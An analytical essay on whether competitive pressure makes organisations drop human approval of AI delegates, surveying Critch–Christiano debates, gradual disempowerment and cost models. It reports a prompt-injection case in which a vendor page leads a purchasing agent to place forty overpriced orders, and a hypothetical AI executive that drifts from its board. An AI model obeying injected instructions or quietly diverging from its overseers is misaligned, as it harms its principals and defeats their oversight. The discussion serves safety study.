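# Human Review or Full Autonomy: How Principals Compete Through AI Delegates

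## Delegates, approval steps and the cost of human speed

An AI delegate is an AI system that makes decisions or acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Delegates now buy household goods, edit files, run computer commands and deploy software. A principal can require the delegate to wait for human approval before it acts, or can let it act alone. Waiting gives a person a chance to catch mistakes, but it limits the delegate to the speed at which people read and decide. A principal without rivals may not mind the delay, but one that competes for customers, trades or military advantage may lose to a rival whose delegate acts without waiting.

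People disagree about whether that pressure forces every principal to stop reviewing, and about what would follow if it did. The law might hold all competitors to a common minimum of human review, or competition might make such a law ineffective. A principal who no longer reviews a faithful delegate's work might still be in charge, or might only appear to be. Discussing these questions requires fairly exact terms for who acts, who checks and when.

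### Principals, delegates and intent alignment

The vocabulary comes largely from economics. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on markets with AI agents, uses "principal" for any party that deploys such an agent, whether a shopper or a business. It gives three reasons to delegate: the agent's time costs less than the principal's, the agent is better at the task, or the principal wants to hide their identity. People may therefore delegate decisions they would have made slightly better themselves, to save the effort.

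The principal and the reviewer can be different. When a company deploys a delegate, an employee usually approves its actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes both roles from the people affected by the delegate's actions, who may have neither deployed it nor agreed to it.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, defines a delegate as an entity that chooses on behalf of a principal under an objective that may differ from the principal's welfare. If U is the delegate's objective and W the principal's welfare, both on the same scale, the gap between them is D = U − W. A delegate may pass work to another delegate, as when a shopping assistant calls on a separate price-comparison agent. Each handover can add another gap, and the total gap between the final delegate's objective and the original principal's welfare is the sum of these gaps.

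A delegate is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. This definition comes from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which used the word "aligned"; he used the fuller term in a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers the delegate's motive but not its competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal really prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned despite its mistake. Review is therefore still useful for catching an intent-aligned delegate's honest errors, but the reviewer doesn't have to check whether the delegate is working against its principal.

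An aligned assistant would also have to decide when to ask. Christiano suggests that it would weigh how much the choice matters to the principal, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too and fail to ask when it should have.

### One purchase, two arrangements

At an approval step, the delegate must wait for human approval before acting. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the relevant context, records the decision and then resumes as the reviewer directed. A developer can set a fixed trigger, such as every payment, or the delegate can request review when it is uncertain. Unlike a fixed trigger, this second method depends on the delegate recognizing that there is something to ask about.

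*Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) describes the "agentic checkout" that Google began to roll out in November 2025. The shopper chooses an item, its size and colour, and a target price, and receives a notification when the price falls far enough. Google will then buy the item from an eligible merchant, but only after the shopper confirms the purchase and shipping details. Shopify's checkout tools for browser agents also require the buyer to confirm before the agent places the order, according to *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026).

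Amazon's shopping assistant can complete a purchase without asking the customer to confirm it. As Amazon described the feature in November 2026, a customer can tell the assistant to buy a pair of headphones at $75 or less, and it buys them with the default payment method once the price drops. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, a guide from when the assistant was called Rufus, it checks the price every 30 minutes, notifies the customer after placing the order and allows 24 hours to cancel. A request can stay active for six months.

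Suppose the price of the headphones falls at two in the morning and rises again at six. A delegate that needs no confirmation buys them at the lower price, while one that asks first sends a notification and misses the price because the shopper is asleep. But confirmation helps if the shopper bought another pair in a store last month and forgot about the standing request. It would prevent the second purchase that the automatic buyer would make.

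The second arrangement is full autonomy, in which the delegate acts without any approval step. People can still have a good deal of influence before and after it acts. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, a technical standard for payments by AI agents, provides for both arrangements. In its "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final checkout and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user signs a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs the order itself. The merchant's software must then verify that the order meets the constraints, which is a simple form of automated review. AP2 also recommends that advance permission expire as soon as the task allows.

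Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use "full autonomy" more strictly, to mean an agent that takes no input once it has started and whose user can only read its logs or press an emergency off-switch. An automatic purchase with a cancellation window would not qualify under this definition. The looser sense matters more for competition, because the delay comes from waiting before the agent acts.

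### Where a human can stand

Scales of automation predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues offer five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These roles describe how the human and the agent divide the work. For questions about speed, it is more useful to ask when the human acts. Zhu and Cai point out that the available information and the delay both depend on the human's position.

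| Position | Delay it adds | What the human sees | What the human can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | None once the delegate starts | Their own instructions | The task, the budget and the limits |
| Approving a plan | One wait per task | The intended steps, without most of the detail | The plan, before the delegate carries it out |
| Approving each action | One wait per action | The exact action, with the context on the screen | That action, before it happens |
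| Watching and interrupting | None, unless the human steps in | Actions as they happen, at the delegate's pace | Whatever is still to come or still reversible |
| Auditing afterwards | None | The record and the results | Future instructions, and perhaps some redress |

Giving a delegate a goal takes the principal the least time but leaves the most undecided. Zhu and Cai give the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. The principal can close some of these gaps by setting limits that software enforces, but must think of them beforehand.

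A reviewer who approves only the plan can catch a bad idea but will miss mistakes in how the delegate carries it out. An office manager may approve a plan to restock printer paper from the usual supplier, and the delegate may then order 400 boxes when the office needed 40. If a reviewer had to approve each action, they would see the order for 400 boxes, but they would also see every other order, and someone who reads hundreds of orders may miss the one that matters.

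Watching a delegate helps only while its action can still be stopped. A one-day delay before an order ships gives a person ample time to intervene, but a payment that can't be recalled gives them none. Zhu and Cai describe asking a person only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. An audit comes later still, but it can show what earlier checks could not, such as whether the goods arrived or whether a month's fifty orders, each sensible on its own, were unwise taken together. Under AP2, the signed permissions and receipts also serve as evidence in a dispute.

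Most principals combine positions and can choose different ones for different actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones. Knowing that a firm reviews its delegate is therefore of little use without also knowing which actions the firm reviews, and at what point.

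Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. So if principals give up approval steps as their delegates improve, someone has chosen that, perhaps under pressure.

### What review costs in people and in time

Take a delegate that makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and suppose that careful review of one decision takes two minutes. Full review then needs 2,000 minutes of human attention for every hour that the delegate works. Divided by 60, that is 33.3, so the principal needs 34 reviewers. In general:

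reviewers needed = decisions per hour × share sent to a human × minutes per review ÷ 60

The 34 reviewers would be busy 98% of the time, with almost no room for breaks or a sudden rush of decisions. If the delegate runs day and night, the principal would have to employ about 143 people on 40-hour weeks to keep 34 on duty for all 168 hours of the week.

A principal can reduce the number of reviewers needed by having them review faster or by sending them fewer decisions. At ten seconds a decision, three reviewers can get through all 1,000 in an hour, but ten seconds is hardly enough for careful review. If the delegate, or a filter in front of it, escalates only 1% of decisions, ten an hour reach a human, and one reviewer spends 20 minutes on them. At that pace, the reviewer could handle 30 an hour, or 3%, before a queue began to build.

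Escalation saves so much labour because nobody looks at the other 990 decisions. The reviewer can't stop a harmful decision among them, however carefully they check their ten, so the safeguard depends heavily on the rule that picks the ten. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats oversight partly as a problem of allocation, because human attention is finite and each escalation uses some of it. Management researchers have long studied the "span of control", the number of subordinates one manager can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends the question to how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The two-minute figure is based on an assumed answer to that question.

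More reviewers can handle the workload, but they don't shorten the delay. With 34 reviewers working in parallel, 1,000 unrelated decisions still go out every hour, each about two minutes late. That delay hardly matters for a paper order, but it adds up when each decision depends on the outcome of the one before, as in a negotiation. Suppose the delegate takes 3.6 seconds per step, or 1,000 steps an hour. With a two-minute review after every step, it completes about 29 an hour and takes more than 34 hours to finish all 1,000. Extra reviewers don't help, because only one decision is ever waiting. If only 1% of the steps are escalated, all 1,000 take an hour and 20 minutes.

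These figures also assume that a reviewer is at the desk when the request arrives. The sleeping shopper needs only seconds to review a request, but it waits hours for them to wake up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer and track how long requests sit in the queue. When the load passes the limit, the system should slow the delegates down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Each remedy either costs money or slows the work, and the slowdown will hurt a principal with a faster rival most.

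### Nominal control

An approval step can remain in place after it has stopped having any effect. The principal then has only nominal control, which is formal authority that no longer changes what the delegate does.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority in firms, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss who knows less than a subordinate may keep formal authority but lose much of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole list overload and the urgency of decisions among the factors that affect a subordinate's real authority. An AI delegate that makes 1,000 decisions an hour gives its human reviewer too many decisions to check and too little time for each.

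Principals can also lose control when a delegate chooses which options they see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that propose options and frame the trade-offs, and argues that such a system can acquire real authority even though managers keep final approval. For example, a shopper might pick from three pairs of headphones after the delegate has already discarded the rest.

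*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that approval is more than a formality only if the reviewer has good enough information to judge by, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that a checkpoint without real power to inspect and override risks becoming ceremonial, and that the reviewer may then take the blame for results they could not meaningfully control.

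A principal can have real control over a delegate without an approval step. For example, a price cap that the merchant's software enforces limits what the delegate can buy, even if the principal never looks at an order.

### Three questions that often run together

People who argue about human review tend to conflate three questions: whether principals drop review, whether dropping it does harm, and whether a principal who drops it has lost control.

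Checking whether the delegate waits for approval before acting usually shows whether a principal has dropped review. The answer may differ by type of action. Review may also have moved, say from each order to a monthly audit.

Assessing the harm from removing review requires comparing outcomes with and without it. The difference depends on how often the delegate errs, how serious and reversible its errors are, and how many of them the reviewer would have caught. Removing a reviewer who approved everything unread takes away very little protection. The assessment also depends on whose harm is counted, since a principal can gain from an unreviewed delegate while its mistakes harm somebody else.

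Control concerns what the principal could still change. People disagree about what being in charge requires, but at a minimum, the delegate should act differently if the principal gives it a different instruction.

Human review, harm and loss of control can occur in almost any combination. A shopper whose automatic order brings the right headphones at the right price, and who cancels the next standing request with a tap, has given up review but suffered no harm and kept control. The office whose unreviewed delegate bought 400 boxes of paper has suffered harm, but it is still in control if it can lower the order limit that afternoon. A manager who approves 300 orders a day without reading them has kept the approval step but has only nominal control over those orders. A company might let a delegate choose its suppliers for years, with good results throughout, and still lose control because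 nobody on the staff knows the suppliers anymore or could place the orders without it.

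## The argument that competition removes human review

Two wholesalers use delegates to answer customers' requests for prices. One delegate replies within seconds. The other drafts its reply just as quickly but waits an hour for an employee to approve it. If customers take the first reasonable offer, the second wholesaler loses orders even when its prices are better. Its owner can drop the approval step or accept a smaller business. She might prefer that every wholesaler check its quotes, but checking her own won't make the others do it.

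In general form, the argument has four steps:

1. Review takes time, so a principal who requires approval acts later than one who doesn't.
2. The principal who acts sooner wins customers, trades or battles.
3. Slower principals copy the faster ones, or they shrink.
4. No principal can restore review alone, because doing so means falling behind again.

Review takes time, though how much varies. Whether speed wins is an empirical question, and the answer differs between markets. A stock trader can lose a trade in a fraction of a second, while a client who commissions a building may not notice an extra day. The gains from speed must also exceed the losses from the unreviewed delegate's mistakes, a balance that payoff models are meant to capture. Whether slow principals copy faster rivals or shrink is also an empirical question, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers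 may turn against a firm that automates everything. The last step follows from the others only if nothing binds all the competitors at once, and we need evidence to know whether a law or an agreement could.

### The human as the slowest part

One old proposal for making AI safe is to let it advise but not act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a "tool" AI. It works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route to a driver. An "agent" AI also carries out the action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people who use tool AIs will lose to people who use agent AIs.

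His argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If human review takes up a fraction h of the time for each decision, speeding up the machine's part can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for example, better software can at most double the system's speed.

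The same rule shows why the pressure to drop review grows as delegates improve. If a delegate needs an hour for each step and the review takes two minutes, dropping the review saves about 3% of the time, which few principals would find worth the risk. If the delegate needs only 3.6 seconds, the same review takes up 97% of the time, so the principal loses nearly all of the delegate's speed by waiting for it.

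Reviewers can also make the results worse. Gwern points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which data to gather and which experiments to try, so a principal who insists on a tool may get worse advice as well as slower action.

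Chess and high-speed trading are favourable cases for this argument because both reward speed or accuracy that anyone can measure. Gwern himself lists things that could slow or stop the change: unusual situations, regulation, fear of rare but enormous losses, and fear of failures that hit many systems at once, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones. He claims only that the pressure will always be there, which is much weaker than claiming that every principal will give in to it.

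### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, extended the argument from single firms to the whole economy. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out, though no single person or machine causes it.

In the first version, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly every firm does. The most automated firms negotiate faster and trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Consumers get cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the web too much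 to shut it down. It gradually uses up the land, water and air that they need to live.

In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of being abandoned for digital currencies. Some governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and the strict ones relax their rules or decline. The outcome is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result whichever participants carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if the people at the front change or one wanders off for a moment. If competition works this way, persuading one firm to keep its reviewers would do little, because another firm would take its place.

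These stories describe the pressure to produce but don't measure it. They do make clear that a defender of human review would have to change the terms of competition more than the conduct of any one company. Critch also gives an example in which having a human in the loop doesn't help. Two countries set up systems to detect an attack and publicly order their staff to retaliate if the system reports one. When a system malfunctions, the staff follow their orders and start a catastrophic war, just as a fully automated system would have.

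### A board that stops checking in

In the comments on the post, Critch argued at length with Paul Christiano, who had earlier defined intent alignment. Christiano asked why a company in the production web would pursue production for its own sake if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. He wrote that an aligned firm would also automate and would trade in the same network just as efficiently, but would then use its wealth as its owners wished. He asked at what point, and through whose decision, the owners would lose out.

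Critch replied with the example of a company whose board of directors oversees an automated chief executive. At first, the board corrects the executive's course in "alignment check-ins". Then it notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the executive to stop holding them. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping the check-ins, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one. The company moves away from what its board would have chosen, even though the executive has followed its instructions throughout.

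Christiano answered that such an executive is plainly misaligned. Alignment research tries to prevent exactly this case, in which the executive keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what the board wants. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them when asked unless you check on him every day. An aligned executive would tell the board openly where things were heading. Even if it had to put most of the firm's money into staying competitive, it could still let the shareholders decide how to use the proceeds.

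Critch and Christiano were partly using "aligned" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that small errors accumulate uncorrected. Critch mentioned, but doubted, the possibility that a nearly aligned delegate might instead notice its errors and move closer to what its principal wants. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work the check-ins would take. If one team could do them in a couple of days, the executive was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If they took a large share of the effort that had gone into training the system, Christiano's description fitted better.

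Christiano also thought that competition would work too slowly to do the damage. Suppose that everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, spending the rest on human purposes. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller still:

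remaining share = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

You would lose about 31% of your relative position during an enormous expansion. This calculation covers the loss from spending on human purposes, but not the loss from delay. A firm can lose a whole order by answering an hour late, whereas it falls behind only slowly if it reinvests a little less than its rivals.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficiency develops within A and makes A more productive. B feels threatened and lets a similar subculture develop. Each change is too small to prompt the leaders to negotiate, and the efficient subcultures eventually cooperate with each other better than A and B do.

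Christiano asked for a concrete example of that cooperation. He argued that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would lose money, so the market would select against it. If it sold its methods for the best price, it would be doing what an aligned American firm should do. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that the parts of a company selected for speed would bargain best and care least about people. Critch gave no worked example of aligned delegates working together against their own principals, which is the weakest point in his case.

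Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought that the failures in the stories looked like ordinary misalignment between each system and its user. She argued that if each delegate were aligned with its own principal, the principals could ask their delegates to work out how to cooperate. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that honest and capable AI advisers would warn governments if competition was about to kill everyone, including their own leaders. He thought that a handful of powers could force a slowdown and were few enough to bargain with one another. He conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought it unlikely. He also conceded that his argument would be weaker if small firms or countries could match the great powers.

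One commenter then described a war in which nobody means to take such a risk. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that are intent-aligned but bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend making hair-trigger threats, the threats are triggered, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, or that such a powerful AI would forecast the danger so poorly. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might see a system do well at other tasks and wrongly conclude that it was good at bargaining.

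Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI system or group. He and Christiano largely agreed that better alignment and better cooperation would each help. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, thought that removing either the alignment failure or the cooperation failure would make the story implausible, and Critch agreed. They left open how reliable a system would have to be before companies deployed it, though Critch expected companies to accept systems reliable enough to give their owners an advantage, even if that fell short of what humanity as a whole needed.

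Neither thought the board would keep meeting once its meetings became a burden. Christiano assumed that an aligned firm would automate fully. They disagreed about what happens to the principal afterwards. That disagreement bears on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, the broader idea that aligned AI can use whatever methods let ruthless rivals gain influence.

### Dependence and lost leverage

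Two works from 2025 offer answers to Christiano's question about where the owners lose out. The first, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), describes an "erosion of control" through growing dependence, which begins with AI systems writing emails and ends with them running supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Once AI systems set the pace, a company needs more of them just to keep up. Staff lose the skills to take over again, and essential services come to rely on automation as they rely on the power grid, so switching off the automation would do more harm than anyone would accept. An army faces the same difficulty if giving up AI would leave it outmatched.

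On this account, each decision to delegate may be sensible, and the delegates need not resist anyone. The board could in principle order a halt, but doing so would now harm the company too much. This is a mechanism that the production web lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it only in general terms, though, and give no data on how quickly people lose the relevant skills or what a return to human management would cost. Elsewhere they urge governments to adopt AI weapons and bring AI into military command, but they also list human control over such command as a problem that needs continual attention.

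The second answer is about the leverage of people in general, not only shareholders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and states depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers. If AI does the work and provides the revenue, economies and governments need people less, so strikes, boycotts and perhaps votes lose much of their force. Aligned delegates could keep enriching their owners while everyone else lost influence.

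Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might fail. States that rely on people for defence or regulation would face similar pressure from their rivals. Employers and workers who expect a task to be automated would also stop investing in the skills to do it, so fewer people would be able to review the machines' work. And the companies that gain from automation could use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. If so, an agreed minimum of human review would be hardest to defend when it mattered most. However, Kulveit and colleagues only forecast the disadvantage to careful companies and don't measure it.

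### Why firms might keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are the best-known opponents of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people and organisations to stay in charge of it. But they accept much of the argument about approval steps. They write that if a person must approve every action, then in most settings either that person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

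They argue that losing approval steps does not necessarily mean losing control. Many methods fall between approving everything and trusting the machine completely, and most have long been familiar to engineers. Companies can audit a system before and during its use, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and have a circuit breaker stop it when it crosses a limit. They can also restrict its access, make its actions reversible, and have it pass uncertain cases to a person. In nuclear power stations, automatic tools handle the few tasks that need superhuman speed, while people control the plant as a whole.

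Companies would adopt these methods largely out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry in safety and was doing well. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Tesla's case was unsettled. Four companies are a small sample, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so market pressure wasn't the only cause of these outcomes. Waymo's success also provides little evidence about approval steps, because the company was careful about when and where to deploy its cars but let them carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

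Narayanan and Kapoor expect races to the bottom where companies can push the cost of accidents onto others, and they look to regulation to end such races. Steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation went through races like this, which stopped once the law made companies bear the cost of poor safety. They think regulation has worked less well for social media because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product. By this reasoning, human review or some substitute for it should survive where errors are visible and expensive for the firm that makes them. Their essay leaves out military AI, so it does not address the argument about battles.

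The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted, whatever cautious institutions do. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. This shows how quickly people can adopt AI, though a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. The argument is stronger for AI companies, which are lightly regulated and use their own models early, and for armed forces.

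The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are useful, but only while AI stays near human ability. A system much more capable than its overseers could get around these checks, so its principal would need it to be aligned as well. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* likewise disputes that AI is a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs. This objection matters less for a delegate that is already faithful, since audits and limits can catch many of its honest mistakes.

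The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* raises a different objection. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to expect chief executives to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that account is fair, those executives might have only nominal control.

### Letting machines work and people decide

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes a way to keep human decisions without giving up speed. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large set of services, each built for a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own long-range goals. Some services might draft plans, while others test them or look for faults. People choose the goals and decide which plans to carry out. They also oversee uses that affect the outside world, but research that only improves the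 underlying software can run at machine speed.

The proposal works best when one human decision covers a great deal of machine work. Suppose a city spends two days choosing a hospital design and then 100 days preparing the site. Skipping the deliberation would save only about 2% of the time, so a rival city would gain little by doing so. Gwern's rule about the slowest part supports Drexler's side in this case, but it counts against him in trading or air defence, where decisions come in rapid succession and each depends on the last.

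People may also approve decisions without having much influence over them. Gwern warns that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback users would care about, and that users check a tool less the more they trust it. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass laws but rely on AI to recommend, draft and explain them. Rival services could reveal hidden drawbacks by criticising each plan, provided they don't all miss the same problems and somebody has time to read their criticisms.

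### What each side expects to see

Both sides expect fast work to stop requiring human approval of every action, so that change can't settle the argument. They disagree about what will replace that approval, how careless firms will fare, and whether principals can change their minds.

| What to watch | If competition removes human control | If firms and the law preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| What replaces approval steps | Little beyond trust in the delegate; more spending that nobody supervises | Audits, limits and monitoring, with more people employed to run them |
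| Firms with weak controls | They grow, and careful rivals copy them | They lose money, customers or licences |
| Countries with strict rules | They relax the rules or fall behind | Their rules end races by making firms pay for accidents |
| High-stakes uses of AI | They spread quickly, led by the boldest users | They spread slowly, after trials in less critical work |
| Attempts to restore human management | Too costly, because staff and skills have gone | Affordable, because people still run the overall system |

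Some of this can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital. Narayanan and Kapoor would watch how quickly new AI applications spread in consequential work, and they predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Christiano's position suggests a test for individual firms. If a board that has stopped holding check-ins asks for its money back or orders a change of course, an aligned executive should comply. Drexler's proposal would look doubtful if customers kept choosing systems that act instead of equally capable ones that present options, even for slow and important decisions.

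Delegates that can work alone for long periods now exist, which makes these tests more pressing. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted in the pair's newsletter that evidence was mounting that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They were discussing Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Google said the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but it didn't define human intervention or make clear whether anyone had approved steps or restarted the work by hand. Kapoor and Narayanan had also co-written a paper, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An observer would need to know both how people had intervened and how reliable the delegate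 was to tell whether a firm had dropped review because the delegate had earned its trust or because a rival had left it no time to check.

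## Models of when review survives rivalry

Simple mathematical models can separate the two reasons for dropping review: trust in the delegate and pressure from a rival. They can also show which quantities decide the outcome and how much each would have to change to reverse it. They can't predict what will happen in a particular market, because most of their numbers are invented.

### One principal without a rival

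A principal without a rival only has to compare the cost of review with the harm it prevents. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put this comparison into a formula. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, from 0 (full review) to 1 (no review). The average cost of an action is then:

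cost = (1 − a)c + a·h(1 + βa)

The term (1 − a)c is the cost of review, and the rest is the harm from unreviewed actions. The parameter β measures how strongly errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer's purchasing agent that reads a vendor's catalogue page containing instructions to treat a competing vendor's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

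Leaving slightly more actions unreviewed saves c on each of them but adds harm of h(1 + 2βa), which grows as a rises. The cost is lowest where the saving equals the added harm:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

With c = 2, h = 1 and β = 1.5, a* is one third, so the principal should review two actions in three. Each action then costs 1.83 on average, compared with 2 under full review and 2.5 with no review.

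The formula for a* applies only when the result lies between 0 and 1. If an unreviewed action does more harm than a review costs, the principal should review everything. If a review costs more than h(1 + 2β), which is four times the harm when β is 1.5, the principal should review nothing. Between these limits, the share of actions that should go unreviewed falls quickly as harm rises relative to review cost. With β at 1.5, Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that this share is 78% when the harm per action is roughly a third of the review cost and 8% when the harm is four fifths of it.

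A principal can therefore drop review without any pressure from competitors. If the delegate in the example improves enough that h falls from 1 to 0.5, a* rises from one third to 1. The principal then saves money by reviewing nothing, and an observer who saw only that the approval step was gone might wrongly attribute the change to rivalry.

The formula assumes that reviewers stop every harmful action they review. If they stop only a share q of them, reviewing an isolated action prevents harm of only qh, and is worth its cost only if qh exceeds c. The employee who reviews may also face different costs from the firm, and so may not find careful review worthwhile even when the firm does. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model workers who choose how much effort to put into checking AI output, while their institution judges them by results.

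Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *h* or *β* in a real deployment. They add that a principal needs a separate value of *a* for each class of action, because the law may require review of some decisions whatever it costs, and the number of reviewers limits how many other decisions people can check.

The delegate can also help decide what a person reviews. In Overman and Bayati (2025), *The Oversight Game*, an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can step in only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' payoffs, a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent can't leave the human worse off. They offer these conditions as a specification for designers and don't assume that existing agents meet them. The human in their model has no competitor,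 however, and so never loses a customer because the agent asked.

### When errors come in clusters

Leaving a fixed share of actions unreviewed makes sense if errors arrive at a steady rate. If one error makes another more likely, a principal might do better to let the delegate work alone until an error occurs, take over for a while, and then hand control back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of switching.

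They first checked whether errors cluster. They labelled wrong actions and wrong claims about the project in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents. They then fitted two statistical models, one of which took recent errors into account, and tested both on 78 sessions they had set aside. The model that used recent errors predicted new ones better, both in those sessions and in 950 runs of another set of agent tasks. This is some evidence that β is above zero, though the 78 test sessions contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. Errors could also cluster because some stretches of work are harder.

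Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which a controller can pass work between a human and an AI system. The simulation penalized human time, checking effort and each handover. A policy that learned when to switch scored better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. When the project began under AI control, the human's share of the time depended on how strongly errors triggered more errors. It was 0.9% at half the baseline strength, 46% at the baseline and 74% at one and a half times the baseline.

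The cost of human control mattered just as much. Raising its fixed part from 75% to 125% of the baseline cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. Yan and colleagues don't model a rival, but losing business through delay would act much like an extra cost of human control, so even moderate competition might remove most of the human's role in such a project. They also assume that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, but acknowledge that slower notice could let errors accumulate before anyone takes over, which might make steady supervision more valuable.

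### Adding a rival

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Two principals compete, and each reviews either all of its delegate's actions or none. Each would earn 3 before any costs. An unreviewed delegate's errors cost its principal L on average. Review prevents a share q of that loss, at a direct cost of c. If only one principal reviews, it loses S because it is slower, and its rival gains S. The table shows your payoff if you are one of the principals.

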